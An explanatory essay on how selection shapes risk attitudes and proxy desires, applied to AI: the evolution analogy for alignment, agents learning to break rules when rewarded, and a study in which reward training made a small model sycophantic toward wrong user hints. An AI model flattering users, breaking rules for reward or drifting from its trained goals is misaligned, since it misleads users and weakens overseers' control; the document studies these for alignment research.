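In a hypothetical population, two types of animal breed true. One always takes the certain option and the other always gambles. The risk is independent if each gambler has its own coin toss, as when a predator catches some animals and misses others. It is shared if a single toss decides the outcome for every gambler in that generation, as can happen in a harsh winter. Economists call these idiosyncratic and aggregate risk.

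When gamblers in a large population face independent risks, about half have 4 offspring and half have 1. Their luck averages out within each generation, so the gambling type multiplies by about 2.5 every time and outgrows the cautious type.

With shared risk, the gamblers multiply by 4 in a good generation and by 1 in a bad one. After T generations, n of them good, each original gambler has 4ⁿ descendants. The logarithm of that number, divided by T, is

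(n/T) ln 4

As T grows, n/T approaches one half, so the gamblers' log growth per generation approaches ½ ln 4 = ln 2. In the long run they multiply by 2 per generation, and the cautious type overtakes them.

| Type | Descendants per founder after 20 generations |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 million |
| Gamblers with independent luck | 91 million |
| Gamblers with shared luck, 10 good generations | 1.0 million |
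| Gamblers with shared luck, averaged over all possible histories | 91 million |

The average in the last row is high because a few very lucky histories produce enormous numbers. With shared luck, the gamblers have a 25% chance of being ahead after 20 generations, 10% after 100 and 3% after 200.

A single formula covers both kinds of risk. Let p(s) be the probability of an environmental state s, such as a harsh winter, and let r(s) be the average number of offspring that a type has in that state. In a large population whose environment varies independently from one generation to the next, the type with the highest value of

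Σ p(s) ln r(s)

takes over. Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, attributes this result to John McNamara and Arthur Robson. Independent luck averages out inside the logarithm, because it affects only r(s). Shared luck averages out outside it, because good and bad generations multiply together. Smith and colleagues point out that the formula gives the average Malthusian log-fitness across environments. They add that the calculation needs absolute fitness, because a geometric mean of relative fitness can mislead.

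The logarithm applies to a type's average number of offspring in a given environment, not to the number a particular individual has. The average of log fitness over environments measures a type's long-run growth, but it doesn't follow that an individual should maximise the expected logarithm of its own number of offspring.

In 1977 John Gillespie approximated how much variance in offspring number reduces a type's fitness when average fitness is close to 1. Shared risk reduces it by about half the variance, and independent risk by about the variance divided by the population size. If we count the certain 2.2 offspring as 1, the gamble has a mean of 1.14 and a variance of 0.46. Shared risk then lowers the gamblers' fitness by about 0.23, to below that of the cautious type. Independent risk lowers it by only about 0.0005 in a population of 1,000.

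### Where risk aversion enters

Selection penalises variance in fitness, even though it has no attitude to risk. In 2007 the geneticist H. Allen Orr traced the penalty to relative fitness. Selection changes a type's share of the population, and equal increases in the type's absolute fitness raise that share by less and less.

For example, if a population starts with equal numbers of gamblers and cautious animals and the gamblers share their luck, a good generation raises the gamblers' share from 50% to 4/(4 + 2.2), or 65%. A bad one lowers it to 1/(1 + 2.2), or 31%. The average is 48%, so the gamblers' expected share falls even though they have more offspring on average. In good generations, their offspring also enlarge the total population, which limits the gain in their share. With independent luck, the total barely fluctuates, and their share rises to 2.5/(2.5 + 2.2), or 53%.

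Diminishing returns can also make an animal cautious, even when each animal's luck is independent of the others'. Okasha's example is a choice between 5 units of food for certain and an even chance of 1 or 9. If the number of offspring equals the square root of the units of food, the certain option yields 2.24 offspring and the gamble yields 2 on average. This caution comes from how food turns into offspring, whereas in Orr's account it comes from how offspring turn into a share of the population.

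### Which utility function gives the right choice

When all risk is independent, evolution leads to standard expected-utility behaviour. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) shows that the fastest-growing type evaluates a gamble over resources by the expected number of offspring those resources produce. Its utility function is then the function that converts resources into offspring.

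When all risk is shared and every member of a type makes the same choice, the right utility is the logarithm of offspring number. Sinn's *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences* (2003) offers a proof that a population with any other preference will almost certainly disappear relative to one with logarithmic utility. Okasha objects that the result holds only for purely shared risk, which is a special case.

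With a mixture of shared and independent risk, no utility function of an individual's own offspring always works. Robson published a striking example in 1996:

- In lottery A, a single coin toss gives everyone either 9 offspring or 1.
- In lottery B, each individual has a separate coin toss for 8.5 offspring or 1.

An individual who cares only about its own offspring should prefer A, which offers a better prize at the same odds. But in the long run, a type that chooses B multiplies by 4.75 per generation, compared with 3 for a type that chooses A. Selection therefore favours a choice that breaks one of the basic rules of expected-utility theory, which is that an agent should never prefer an option that is worse for it in some outcomes and better in none.

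Mixed risk can also arise from the animals' own behaviour. In the earlier choice between 2.2 offspring and the gamble, suppose that all gamblers win or lose together, and that each member of a new type gambles with probability q. The type averages 2.2 + 1.8q offspring in good generations and 2.2 − 1.2q in bad ones. Its long-run growth is highest when q is about 0.31. It then multiplies by 2.75 in good generations and 1.83 in bad ones, a geometric mean of 2.25, and outgrows both the gamblers and the cautious type. Biologists call this bet-hedging. An individual with logarithmic utility would never gamble here, so logarithmic utility can lead to the wrong behaviour even when luck is shared.

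Expected utility can still work if the individual cares about something different. Okasha describes an argument by Philip Curry, based on work by Grafen and McNamara, that utility should be an animal's number of offspring divided by the population average. In a population of the bet-hedging type, the certain option gives a relative number of offspring of 2.2/2.75 = 0.8 in good generations and 2.2/1.83 = 1.2 in bad ones. The gamble gives 1.45 and 0.55. Both options average 1, so an animal with this utility would be indifferent between them, as it should be if some animals are to take each option. If fewer than 31% of the population gambled, gambling would be the better choice.

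The same preference can look like pessimism, because an animal that counted only its own offspring would make the same comparison if it treated bad generations as 60% likely instead of 50%. Okasha notes that this resembles theories of human choice in which people weight outcomes by something other than their true probabilities. In experiments, rats have broken the rules of expected utility in roughly the same ways as people. This similarity is suggestive, but it doesn't show that shared risk caused the pattern in either species.

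Okasha also doubts that evolution could easily produce a preference for relative number of offspring, because an animal would have to track how many offspring everyone else was having. An animal that cares about its own number of offspring, or about food and sex, may be the best that selection can produce, even though it would sometimes choose wrongly.

### Continuous reproduction and a laboratory test

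The difference between shared and independent risk depends partly on how a population reproduces. Robson and Robalino discuss a 2013 model by Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes in which animals breed and die continuously, at rates that do not depend on age. If a shared environment makes the population grow at a rate of 0.2 half the time and 0.4 the other half, its long-run growth rate is the ordinary average, 0.3. Over a very short interval, W is so close to 1 that taking logarithms adds no penalty for variance.

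Real animals must grow up before they can breed, so their birth rates depend on age. Robson and Larry Samuelson found that the difference between independent and shared risk generally returns once birth or death rates depend on age. Independent risk is usually better for long-run growth, but not always.

Oprea and Robalino tested whether people dislike shared risk more than independent risk. Each participant chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50. A laser then fired at a random height. The participant earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes, but participants playing alone stacked 19.5 on average.

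Participants took less risk when their choice also set the stacks of 30 other people facing the same laser. Another version tested whether this was due to discomfort about gambling on others' behalf. Participants chose only for themselves but still faced the same laser as 30 others, and they were again more cautious. The extra caution disappeared if the set-up made them likely to win when the others lost.

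The pattern fits the theory, but the effect is small. Robson and Robalino describe risk attitudes with the utility function xʳ, where x is money and a lower r means more caution. The estimate of r was 0.738 for participants playing alone and 0.0118 lower when they also chose for others. For someone with an r of 0.738, this is a change of about a fifth of a box. The theory also concerns luck shared across a large population, so applying it to 31 people requires assuming that evolution left us with a general dislike of sharing bad luck.

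### Matching the odds

In 2011 Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published a model in which shared risk favours a precise amount of randomness. Each individual chooses action a or action b. In each generation, action a succeeds for everyone with probability p, and otherwise action b succeeds for everyone. Individuals that chose the successful action have m offspring, and the rest have none.

Let f be the inherited probability of choosing a. In a large population, a fraction f of the type chooses a, so the type multiplies by mf when a succeeds and by m(1 − f) when b does. Its long-run growth rate is

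ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The slope of this expression with respect to f is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero only when f = p. The best inherited chance of choosing an action is therefore the chance that it succeeds. Psychologists call this behaviour probability matching.

If option a succeeds 80% of the time and option b succeeds the other 20%, an individual that always chooses a succeeds 80% of the time. An individual that matches these probabilities, choosing a 80% of the time and b 20% of the time, succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. But if all members of a type choose a, the type dies out the first time b succeeds, which takes five generations on average.

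Subtracting a type's growth rate from the best possible rate gives the cost of choosing some other f:

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, between the environment's odds and the type's choices. With p = 0.8 and f = 0.9, the loss is 0.044 per generation. After 100 generations, the type would be about 1% as large as one that matched the odds.

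Exact matching is the best rule only when individuals share the risk and the wrong choice leaves no offspring. In the choice between 2.2 offspring and a gamble, good and bad generations were equally likely, but the best share of gamblers was 31% rather than 50% because neither choice left anyone childless. If each individual in the 80% example faced its own state, the best rule would be to always choose a. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, calculate that if the state is shared in only half of the generations, the best probability of choosing a is 0.88.

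### Two applications to AI agents

Brennan and colleagues replace the animals with copies of an AI agent. Each copy must either complete a task or follow a rule that conflicts with it. For example, a user might request a sensitive document, which the copy can either send or withhold. A state shared by all the copies determines which action earns a reward. Copies that chose that action produce more copies, and the others produce none.

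Under these assumptions, the matching theorem applies unchanged. The fastest-growing population completes the task as often as the environment rewards doing so. If people never reward breaking a rule, that population never breaks it.

The paper also analyses an agent that learns these frequencies by counting rewards. Suppose it has learned never to send a certain document from 100 encounters with people, and then enters a test environment that rewards only completed tasks. It takes about 100 further encounters before most copies of the agent break the rule, but an evaluator who checks one random copy at each encounter will probably see a violation within the first 12.

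Whether these theorems describe real AI systems is a matter of interpretation. Brennan and colleagues compare the copying to training that keeps a model's successful instances and drops the rest, and to customers who give more work to an agent that did well. These comparisons support matching only if the copies succeed or fail together. If each customer judges a separate copy independently, selection favours the action that customers reward more often. Matching also reproduces whatever the environment rewards, which may not be good conduct.

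Their experiments with small neural networks show that the training method also affects whether networks learn to match. Networks trained to predict which action would earn a reward came close to matching when they were trained repeatedly on their past experience. Networks trained with REINFORCE, a method that makes rewarded actions more likely, instead moved towards always choosing the more frequently rewarded action. That maximises the expected reward of each copy, much as the gambling animals maximised their expected number of offspring.

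*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the same growth cost to measure how quickly a population adjusts when the odds change. In its main example, the probability that *a* succeeds rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is best under the new odds. The table shows how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of the resulting cost.

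| How behaviour changes | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection only | 145 |
| Selection, plus learning that offspring inherit | 22 |
| Selection and inherited learning, plus a search among new variants | 6.2 |

The model assumes that learning and search always move behaviour towards the best value, so these figures measure how much such abilities would help, not whether an AI system would have them.

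Lo and Zhao then suppose that an evaluator gives the searching agents a target of 0.55 instead of the correct 0.6. The agents converge on 0.55 and keep losing about 0.5% of their growth per generation. Generating more variants only makes them converge sooner. Selection eventually corrects the population, because the individuals that already chose a with probability 0.6 outgrow the rest, but in the long run the remaining loss takes about 68 generations to halve. The proof requires that some individuals have the right behaviour from the start and that selection depends on real success instead of the evaluator's score. If developers used the same faulty score to decide which agents to copy, selection would not correct the error.

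## Why evolved agents want things other than fitness

The utility functions that fit risky choices all depend on offspring, but a hungry animal looks for food. Humans know that eating and sex can lead to descendants, and they still want both for their own sake. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines agents who care only about passing on their genes. They have sex only to reproduce and eat only because they have concluded that reproduction requires food, so they turn down sweets that would harm their prospects. Such agents would seem to leave more descendants than we do. Two economic models suggest that selection produced us instead because individuals don't know enough for a simple wish for descendants to work well.

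### Information that individuals lack

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) models an individual who chooses an action x, such as how much fat to eat. The individual's number of offspring, y, depends on x and on an unknown state of the world, σ. Two signals carry information about σ. Signal s reflects conditions that stayed the same over evolutionary time, such as the energy in fatty food, and signal t reflects local conditions, such as where the prey is and how strong it looks.

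An imaginary designer sees s and gives the individual a utility function. The individual then sees t and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The designer stands for generations of mutation and selection, which the model leaves out.

If the individual knew both signals, the best utility function would be the number of offspring. But nobody is born knowing, for example, that a mate with a compatible immune system is likely to have healthier children. Instead, such mates seem to smell good. Alternatively, the utility function could change with every detail of t and reward the right action each time, but the individual would be an automaton with no use for evidence.

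Rayo and Robson consider both possibilities unrealistic. They study an individual that does not know s and whose utility function does not vary with t, and prove that it makes the best choice given both signals if its utility is

U = y + α(x, s)

where α is a taste for the action itself. Except by coincidence, offspring alone would lead to worse choices. The proof assumes diminishing returns to each action. It also assumes that higher signals make a higher σ more likely, that a higher σ makes every action more worthwhile, and that doing more of one action never makes another less worthwhile.

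For example, let σ be the best amount of fat to eat, and let y = −(x − σ)², so that fitness falls with the square of the error. Evolutionary history points to 10 units, local signs point to 6, and both are equally reliable. The best choice is 8. An individual that cared only about offspring would choose 6, because it knows only the local signs. It chooses 8 if its utility is

U = y − (x − 10)²

In general, the weight on the taste is the variance of t divided by the variance of s. If the variance of t is four times that of s, the weight is 4 and the individual chooses 9.2.

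Rayo and Robson apply this to hikers on Baffin Island, who fear polar bears more than rivers although rivers are more dangerous overall. Hikers rarely have a good local reason to approach a bear, but they often have good reasons to cross a river, so it makes sense for the fear of bears to leave less room for judgement.

They also consider two animals that choose one after the other. The second animal can learn from the first one's choice, which reflects both s and the first animal's signal. If s is as precise as each animal's signal, the second animal should give the first one's choice a weight of 2/3 and its own signal 1/3. If s is eight times as precise, the weights are 9/10 and 1/10. This may explain why monkeys quickly learn to fear snakes by watching a frightened monkey, but are much harder to teach to fear flowers. However, nobody has measured the precision of s for snakes or bears,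 so these examples only illustrate the model.

The utility function in the theorem still includes offspring, so the model explains why evolution would add a taste for food to a wish for descendants, but not why that wish might be weak or missing. Rayo and Robson point out that the split between offspring and other things in the utility function is not unique, because y depends on x and σ, so the same preferences can be written without mentioning offspring.

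The result also holds only if individuals do not treat their own tastes as evidence. Suppose someone estimates that the best amount is 6 units but craves 10. If they realised that the craving summarised ancestral experience, they would revise their estimate to 8. The craving would then pull them from 8 to 9, so they would count the same information twice.

### Mistakes in close decisions

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, start from errors of judgement. An animal can accept or reject an option, such as eating a piece of food. It survives long enough to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. It receives a noisy signal about each probability and has to use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Let δ be its estimate of p − q.

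Success has a utility of 1, and accepting the option has a utility of u whatever happens next. The animal accepts when u + δ is positive, so it is indifferent when δ = −u. The best value of u is the one for which

E(p − q | δ = −u) = 0

When the animal is undecided, accepting and rejecting should be equally good on average. If its estimates are already right in close decisions, u should be zero, and the animal needs no taste for food.

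A taste for food can help even an animal that usually overrates food. Suppose the true advantage of eating averages 0.05 + 0.5δ, where δ is the animal's estimate. When the estimate is 0.3, the true advantage averages only 0.2. But when the estimate is −0.05, the true advantage averages 0.025, so without a taste for food the animal would refuse a meal worth eating. The best strength for the taste, u, is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. If the estimates were less informative, so that the true advantage averaged 0.05 + 0.1δ, the best u would be 0.5. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why the urges to blink and to cough are so hard to resist, since we rarely have good reasons to override them.

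The strength of a taste therefore depends on the mistakes an animal makes in close decisions, not on the average value of what it likes. An animal that enjoys sex and knows how to get it doesn't need to enjoy courtship as well.

Selection can correct these mistakes more easily through tastes than by giving animals better knowledge. A small mutation can slightly increase an animal's taste for carrots, and animals with useful tastes will leave more offspring. Knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would require far more elaborate changes to the brain. Samuelson and Swinkels also cite a 2001 model by Robson in which individuals learn from experience which foods are useful. Individuals have too few descendants to judge foods by that number alone, so they learn better if they also value nutrients.

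The model can explain why temptation depends on what is in view. In one example, the best value of u is 0.125 for an option that is out of sight and 0.375 for one in front of the animal, because the animal's information is less useful when the option is in view. Selection could produce this difference of 0.25 by making it unpleasant to leave visible food uneaten. People who put the cashews back in the cupboard before dinner are avoiding this unpleasantness.

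Fear is another example. Suppose crossing a snake-infested swamp is fatal once in 1,000 times and otherwise gives no sign of danger, while eating a poisonous mushroom is fatal twice in 1,000 times and otherwise makes the person ill. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe and crosses it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of dying. Someone who makes the same mistake about the mushroom will almost certainly fall ill, survive and stop eating it. A fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful for snakes than for mushrooms, even though eating one mushroom is more likely to kill than crossing the swamp once.

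Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule for all signals is unrealistic, but argue that any real brain must process information too coarsely to distinguish all the situations it meets. A greater difficulty is that the model's predictions depend on fine details. Tastes are usually stronger where information is poorer, but one of their examples shows the reverse. Unless we know what mistakes our ancestors made, the model is consistent with almost any taste.

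### Two ways in which utility might resemble fitness

In both models, a successful utility function leads individuals to the options with the highest expected fitness. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, warns against inferring that utility and fitness are the same kind of quantity. Schulz thinks it is often roughly true that they rank options in the same order, but rejects the further claim that utility has the same role in economics as fitness has in biology.

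One reason is that selection improves existing traits in small steps and can stop at a local peak, whereas an economic agent compares all the available options. Another reason appears when the functions change. Prairie dogs dig tunnels to protect themselves from extreme temperatures. If they averaged 1.8 offspring above ground and 2.1 in tunnels, the tunnels would be an improvement, because both figures are numbers of offspring.

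Suppose a person gives a new car a utility of 10 but, unable to afford it, comes to prefer their old car and gives it a utility of 12. This does not show that they are better off than if they had bought the new car. Standard theory lets us rescale any utility function, so the old car's utility under the new preferences could equally well be 1.2.

Schulz concludes that selection and rational choice lead to the same outcome only if fitness and utility rank the options identically and the best option nearby is also the best overall. If preferences change, the old and new utilities must also be comparable, for example through measured pleasure.

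A locally equivalent utility need not meet even the first of these conditions, because it may rank distant options quite differently from log fitness.

### A taste for sugar

This is how a proxy preference can match fitness in one environment and fail in another. Suppose that log fitness depends on daily sugar intake, x, in grams:

m(x) = 0.002x − 0.00001x²

People like sweetness, and their utility is simply U = x.

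| Sugar per day | Log fitness | Slope of log fitness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 g | 0.036 | 0.0016 | 20 |
| 40 g | 0.064 | 0.0012 | 40 |
| 100 g | 0.100 | 0 | 100 |
| 200 g | 0 | −0.0020 | 200 |

If fruit and honey never provide more than 40 g a day, utility and log fitness rank the available amounts in the same order. Someone who loves sweetness eats exactly as much as someone who wants descendants and knows the formula for m(x), so selection cannot favour either motive. When shops sell unlimited sugar, the person who loves sweetness keeps eating past 100 g, where the person who wants descendants stops. Even small amounts of an artificial sweetener make the two behave differently, because it tastes sweet but provides no energy.

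Selection can act on the taste for sugar if people inherit it in different strengths. Suppose the average strength, k, is 1, and people eat 20 × k grams of sugar a day where it is scarce and 200 × k grams where it is plentiful. At k = 1, the slope of log fitness with respect to k is 0.032 in the old environment and −0.4 in the new one. Selection therefore strengthened the taste when sugar was scarce, but now weakens it until k falls to 0.5 and people eat 100 grams a day.

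With a genetic variance of 0.02, the population closes about 1.6% of the remaining gap each generation. Halving the gap takes 43 generations, or about 1,100 years if a generation lasts 25 years. A locally equivalent utility changes as soon as the environment does and now decreases with k, but the people still prefer more sugar.

### From contraception to AI

Many writers on AI alignment see contraception as a clearer failure than sugar, because it lets people satisfy a desire that led to reproduction without reproducing. They argue that selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, but when humans became intelligent enough to understand this, they invented condoms instead of making the spread of their genes their goal. In the same way, training an AI to behave well might produce a system that wants something else, and the difference might appear only in new conditions.

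Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the book, paraphrases their argument that knowing how a mind evolved or was trained is little help in predicting what it will want in other environments, just as it would have been hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* places the argument in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", and Soares repeated the analogy on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

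In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that humans do not literally optimise for genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things, which Soares hopes is uncontroversial. The second is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that humans value genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Soares accepts that this second claim is more open to dispute.

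Under its usual conditions, Lande's equation supports the premise that selection raised our ancestors' fitness, but it has no bearing on what they wanted. People's choices are the evidence that they do not maximise fitness. For example, some use contraception when they could afford to raise another child.

### Whether fitness was the target

Sotala's *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* disputes the premise that evolution optimised humans for fitness. Sotala argues that selection targets particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them. In Sotala's example, a breeder who prefers pale moths lets all the pale ones breed, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The gene variant for paleness rises from 60% to 67.5% of the population in one generation. Each copy of it leaves 45 copies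 on average, compared with 32.5 for the dark variant. Those averages are the variants' fitnesses, although the breeder was selecting for colour.

The colour that natural selection favours can change. Soot from factories gave dark peppered moths better camouflage in English cities, and cleaner air later favoured pale ones again. Sotala argues that training an AI to classify pictures is different because the target stays the same. An AI might therefore keep its trained goal more reliably than humans kept any goal of maximising fitness. *Concepts of fitness and selection* gives some academic support to the view that fitness is a measure. It considers four definitions of fitness and argues that each measures the intensity of selection, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

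The commenter leogao replied that selection does not choose colours at random. The breeder starts with a preferred colour and makes fitness depend on it, but for wild moths the environment determines which colour helps them survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction are closer to the real target. Targets also change in AI. A system that learns Go by playing copies of itself may benefit from a trick until the copies learn to counter it. Sotala answered that such a system is always rewarded for winning, whereas bacteria may be selected first to produce a toxin and later to stop producing it.

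Over a single generation, saying that selection favours "darker" differs mostly in wording from saying that it favours higher log fitness. "Darker" is the direction in which the population moves, and log fitness increases as it moves that way. When the air clears, selection no longer favours "darker", but the slope of log fitness still describes what it favours. This supports leogao's description as long as fitness does not depend on the rest of the population.

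Sotala also disputes the claim that contraception broke an old link between sex and offspring. Foragers have long limited their families by other means, including infanticide. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists recorded infanticide after 54 of 141 births. People needed to want to raise children as well as to have sex, and they have always weighed children against other things. In a 2022 study, 78% of respondents had children or wanted them. On this account, people still have the desires evolution gave them, and modern conditions only change the balance among those desires.

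Leogao agreed that the desires are old, but denied that this makes humans an example of successful alignment. The argument requires only that the same desires now lead to fewer children than they once did. In the sugar example, the taste stays the same while its effect on fitness reverses.

### Whether humans are a success

Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, estimates that humans are, by numbers, more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, which makes human intelligence an enormous gain in evolutionary terms. If intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations built by other species. Grace, in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, similarly finds it plausible that humanity is doing "astonishingly well" by the standard of natural selection, though with a serious risk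 of destroying itself.

The missing ruins are weak evidence, because we have no sign that any other species became intelligent enough to build cities. A larger problem is the choice of score. The pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, not those that increase the total number of copies. Suppose a gene helps its carriers reproduce slightly more, but each copy makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. The gene will spread even if it drives the species to extinction.

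The earlier model of aggressive animals works in the same way, so the gradient result supports TekhneMakre's view that the size of the human population is not a reliable measure of what selection within it favours. Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, which Lande's equation does not cover. TekhneMakre thinks selection within species was the main force shaping humans.

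The two continued in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, where Cannell argued that human brains have been reshaping the world for about 10,000 years and have raised human fitness enormously, so any gap between what brains pursue and what selection favours must have had little effect. A few people pursue offspring single-mindedly, including men who go to great lengths to donate sperm. In Cannell's view, individual failures matter little because a population can do well even if most of its members fail.

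TekhneMakre answered that people who want almost anything will seek technology and power, and that a growing population may be a side effect. To find out what people want, we should look at what they choose. Few men volunteer as sperm donors, and many couples who could raise more children avoid having them.

During the exchange, TekhneMakre stopped describing humans as misaligned with evolution, on the grounds that evolution does not plan and has no utility function in the sense that people do. TekhneMakre instead used the term "selection-misalignment", in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. This term does not require identifying a function that evolution maximises, which may not exist when selection is cyclical.

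Low birth rates may not last. One commenter on Cannell's post predicted that people who want children will leave more descendants than people who only want sex, so the population will come to want children more. The same follows from the Breeder's Equation if the desire is heritable and raises fitness, unless correlated traits cancel the gain. Another commenter doubted that genes would matter much, because culture is changing birth rates faster than selection can.

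### How far the analogy reaches

After the exchange with leogao, Sotala distinguished two versions of the argument about AI. The weak version is that a goal learned in one context may have different effects in another, so we can't assume that an AI will keep doing what its developers intended. Sotala accepts this. The strong version is that human history gives us strong reason to expect an AI's behaviour to diverge beyond recognition from its training goal. Sotala rejects this because most people still want children and pursue the things their ancestors wanted.

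In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight takes the weaker reading of falling birth rates, that the one example we have suggests a new intelligent system might not keep doing what we want after circumstances change. A speaker in the fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy* is more pessimistic, arguing that parental love tracks fitness less closely in industrial societies because parents have more ways to help their children that do not add descendants. On this view, the gap will widen as agents become more capable, because anything they do not explicitly value will be lost.

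Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* disputes a related inference about abilities. Humans learn within their lifetimes, and their civilisation advanced far faster than their genes changed. Some writers therefore expect AI training to produce a similar inner learning process that suddenly outpaces the training. That prediction is about the speed of learning, so it could fail even if training does produce unintended goals.

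Cannell's optimism relies on large populations, in which extremes average out. If a single AI suddenly took control, Cannell thinks the better comparison would be one medieval person taking over the world by magic. He puts the chance that such a world would still score reasonably well on genetic fitness at 50% to 90%, which he considers far too low for comfort.

We cannot use the slope of log fitness to choose between these forecasts, because different motives are compatible with the same slope. The economic models are more helpful. In Rayo and Robson's model, an individual that knew everything relevant would do best by caring only about offspring, so we might expect a well-informed AI to need fewer proxies than our ancestors did. But the model shows only that this goal would lead to the best choices, and selection cannot remove a different goal that leads to the same choices.

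## What selection does to traits in AI systems

AI developers also select for behaviour without knowing which goals will produce it. After a language model has learned to predict text, they usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a sum, or another model that imitates people's judgements. With either kind of grader, some traits become more common among the answers, and the Price equation describes the change.

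### Answers as a population

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat each pairing of a prompt and an answer as a member of a population. Its frequency is the probability that the pair occurs. Let ω be the factor by which an update changes this probability. Since ω averages 1, it corresponds to relative fitness. If s is an answer's score for some trait, such as politeness, the average score changes by

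Δs̄ = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

The last term, transmission, is zero for any trait we can measure from the text alone. For example, an answer's politeness doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are polite, and polite answers happen to be correct more often. The grader rewards only correctness. If an update multiplies the probability of polite answers by 1.2 on average, 48% of answers will be polite afterwards. The increase of 0.08 is the covariance between politeness and the factor by which the update multiplies each answer's probability. Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for cases where training makes a trait more or less common although the reward does not explicitly target it.

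The first test replaces the language model with a table of probabilities for 512 prompts and 16 possible actions per prompt. Each of the 8,192 prompt-action pairs has a hidden quality that sets its chance of a reward. Each pair also either has or lacks a trait that does not affect the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and became rarer when the correlation was negative. If no pair had the trait, it could not spread.

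The Price equation reproduced these changes exactly, as it must for a fixed trait. A trait that had no effect on reward still changed because it was correlated with quality.

### Following a hint

The second test used a real language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Soubki and colleagues trained it on arithmetic questions with four possible answers, and most prompts included a user's guess at the right one. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The user's guess was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and some runs included no guesses. Each run had 100 updates, and for each update the model answered 16 new questions eight times each.

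The team measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, on 512 separate questions. They asked each question twice, with a different wrong hint each time, and recorded how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time came to follow almost every wrong hint. Models trained with 10% or 25% accurate hints, or with none, ended with scores near zero. The summed covariances matched the final change in sycophancy to within 0.033.

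Comparing copying with guessing helps explain the dividing line. A model that can't do the sum and guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. Copying a hint that is right 10% of the time does worse than guessing, copying one that is right 25% of the time does equally well, and copying one that is right half the time doubles the model's reward.

Following hints was therefore a way of earning reward, whereas the trait in the table only accompanied a way of earning it. Cov(ω, s) corresponds to the selection differential, S, in the finch example, so it doesn't show whether the selection gradient, β, is zero. Soubki and colleagues' definition of hitchhiking covers both cases.

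Their opening example has the same ambiguity. They present the male widowbird's long tail as a trait that correlates with fitness without causing it. But in the experiment they cite, the biologist Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males mated more successfully. That suggests selection acts on the tail itself.

### Features inside a model

A model's internal activity can also count as a trait. Soubki and colleagues studied a model with 2 billion parameters using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's activity down into thousands of features. They chose five features whose activity correlated positively with correct answers to school maths problems, five that correlated negatively, and five with almost no correlation. They then trained the model for 20 updates.

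The transmission term matters for these traits, because training can change how strongly a given piece of text activates a feature. The main experiment removed this effect by training only the layers after the measured one. Features positively correlated with correct answers generally became more active, and negatively correlated ones less active. For the ten correlated features, the covariance predicted the change at each update with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02.

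When the team trained every layer, transmission was often large. It averaged 55% of the size of the observed change for the five positively correlated features, compared with 2% for the five negatively correlated ones. For one feature, selection and transmission had opposite signs. Over the first three updates, answers that activated the feature became more common, which raised its average by about 0.10. But the same text came to activate it less, which lowered the average by about 0.15. Someone who tracked only the average would have seen a small fall and missed that selection favoured the feature.

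### How far the covariance resembles G

With several traits, we can split Cov(ω, s) as Frank does, into the covariance matrix of the traits and the slopes of ω on each of them. Like G, this matrix produces correlated responses, because selection on one trait moves others that occur in the same answers. It also prevents change in any direction in which the traits don't vary. Brennan and colleagues describe a similar effect of absolute prohibitions on AI agents. Because later training cannot undo a prohibition, it also cannot correct a mistaken one.

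If answers keep their scores from one update to the next, the matrix also corresponds to P, because everything we can observe about an answer carries over. Finches, by contrast, pass on only part of the variation in their bills.

The resemblance does not extend to prediction. A biologist can estimate G from a pedigree and use it to forecast the response to next year's selection. Soubki and colleagues need the updated model to calculate ω, so their covariance can explain a change only after it has happened. They describe it as accounting, and note that forecasting would need further assumptions of the kind Lande made about traits.

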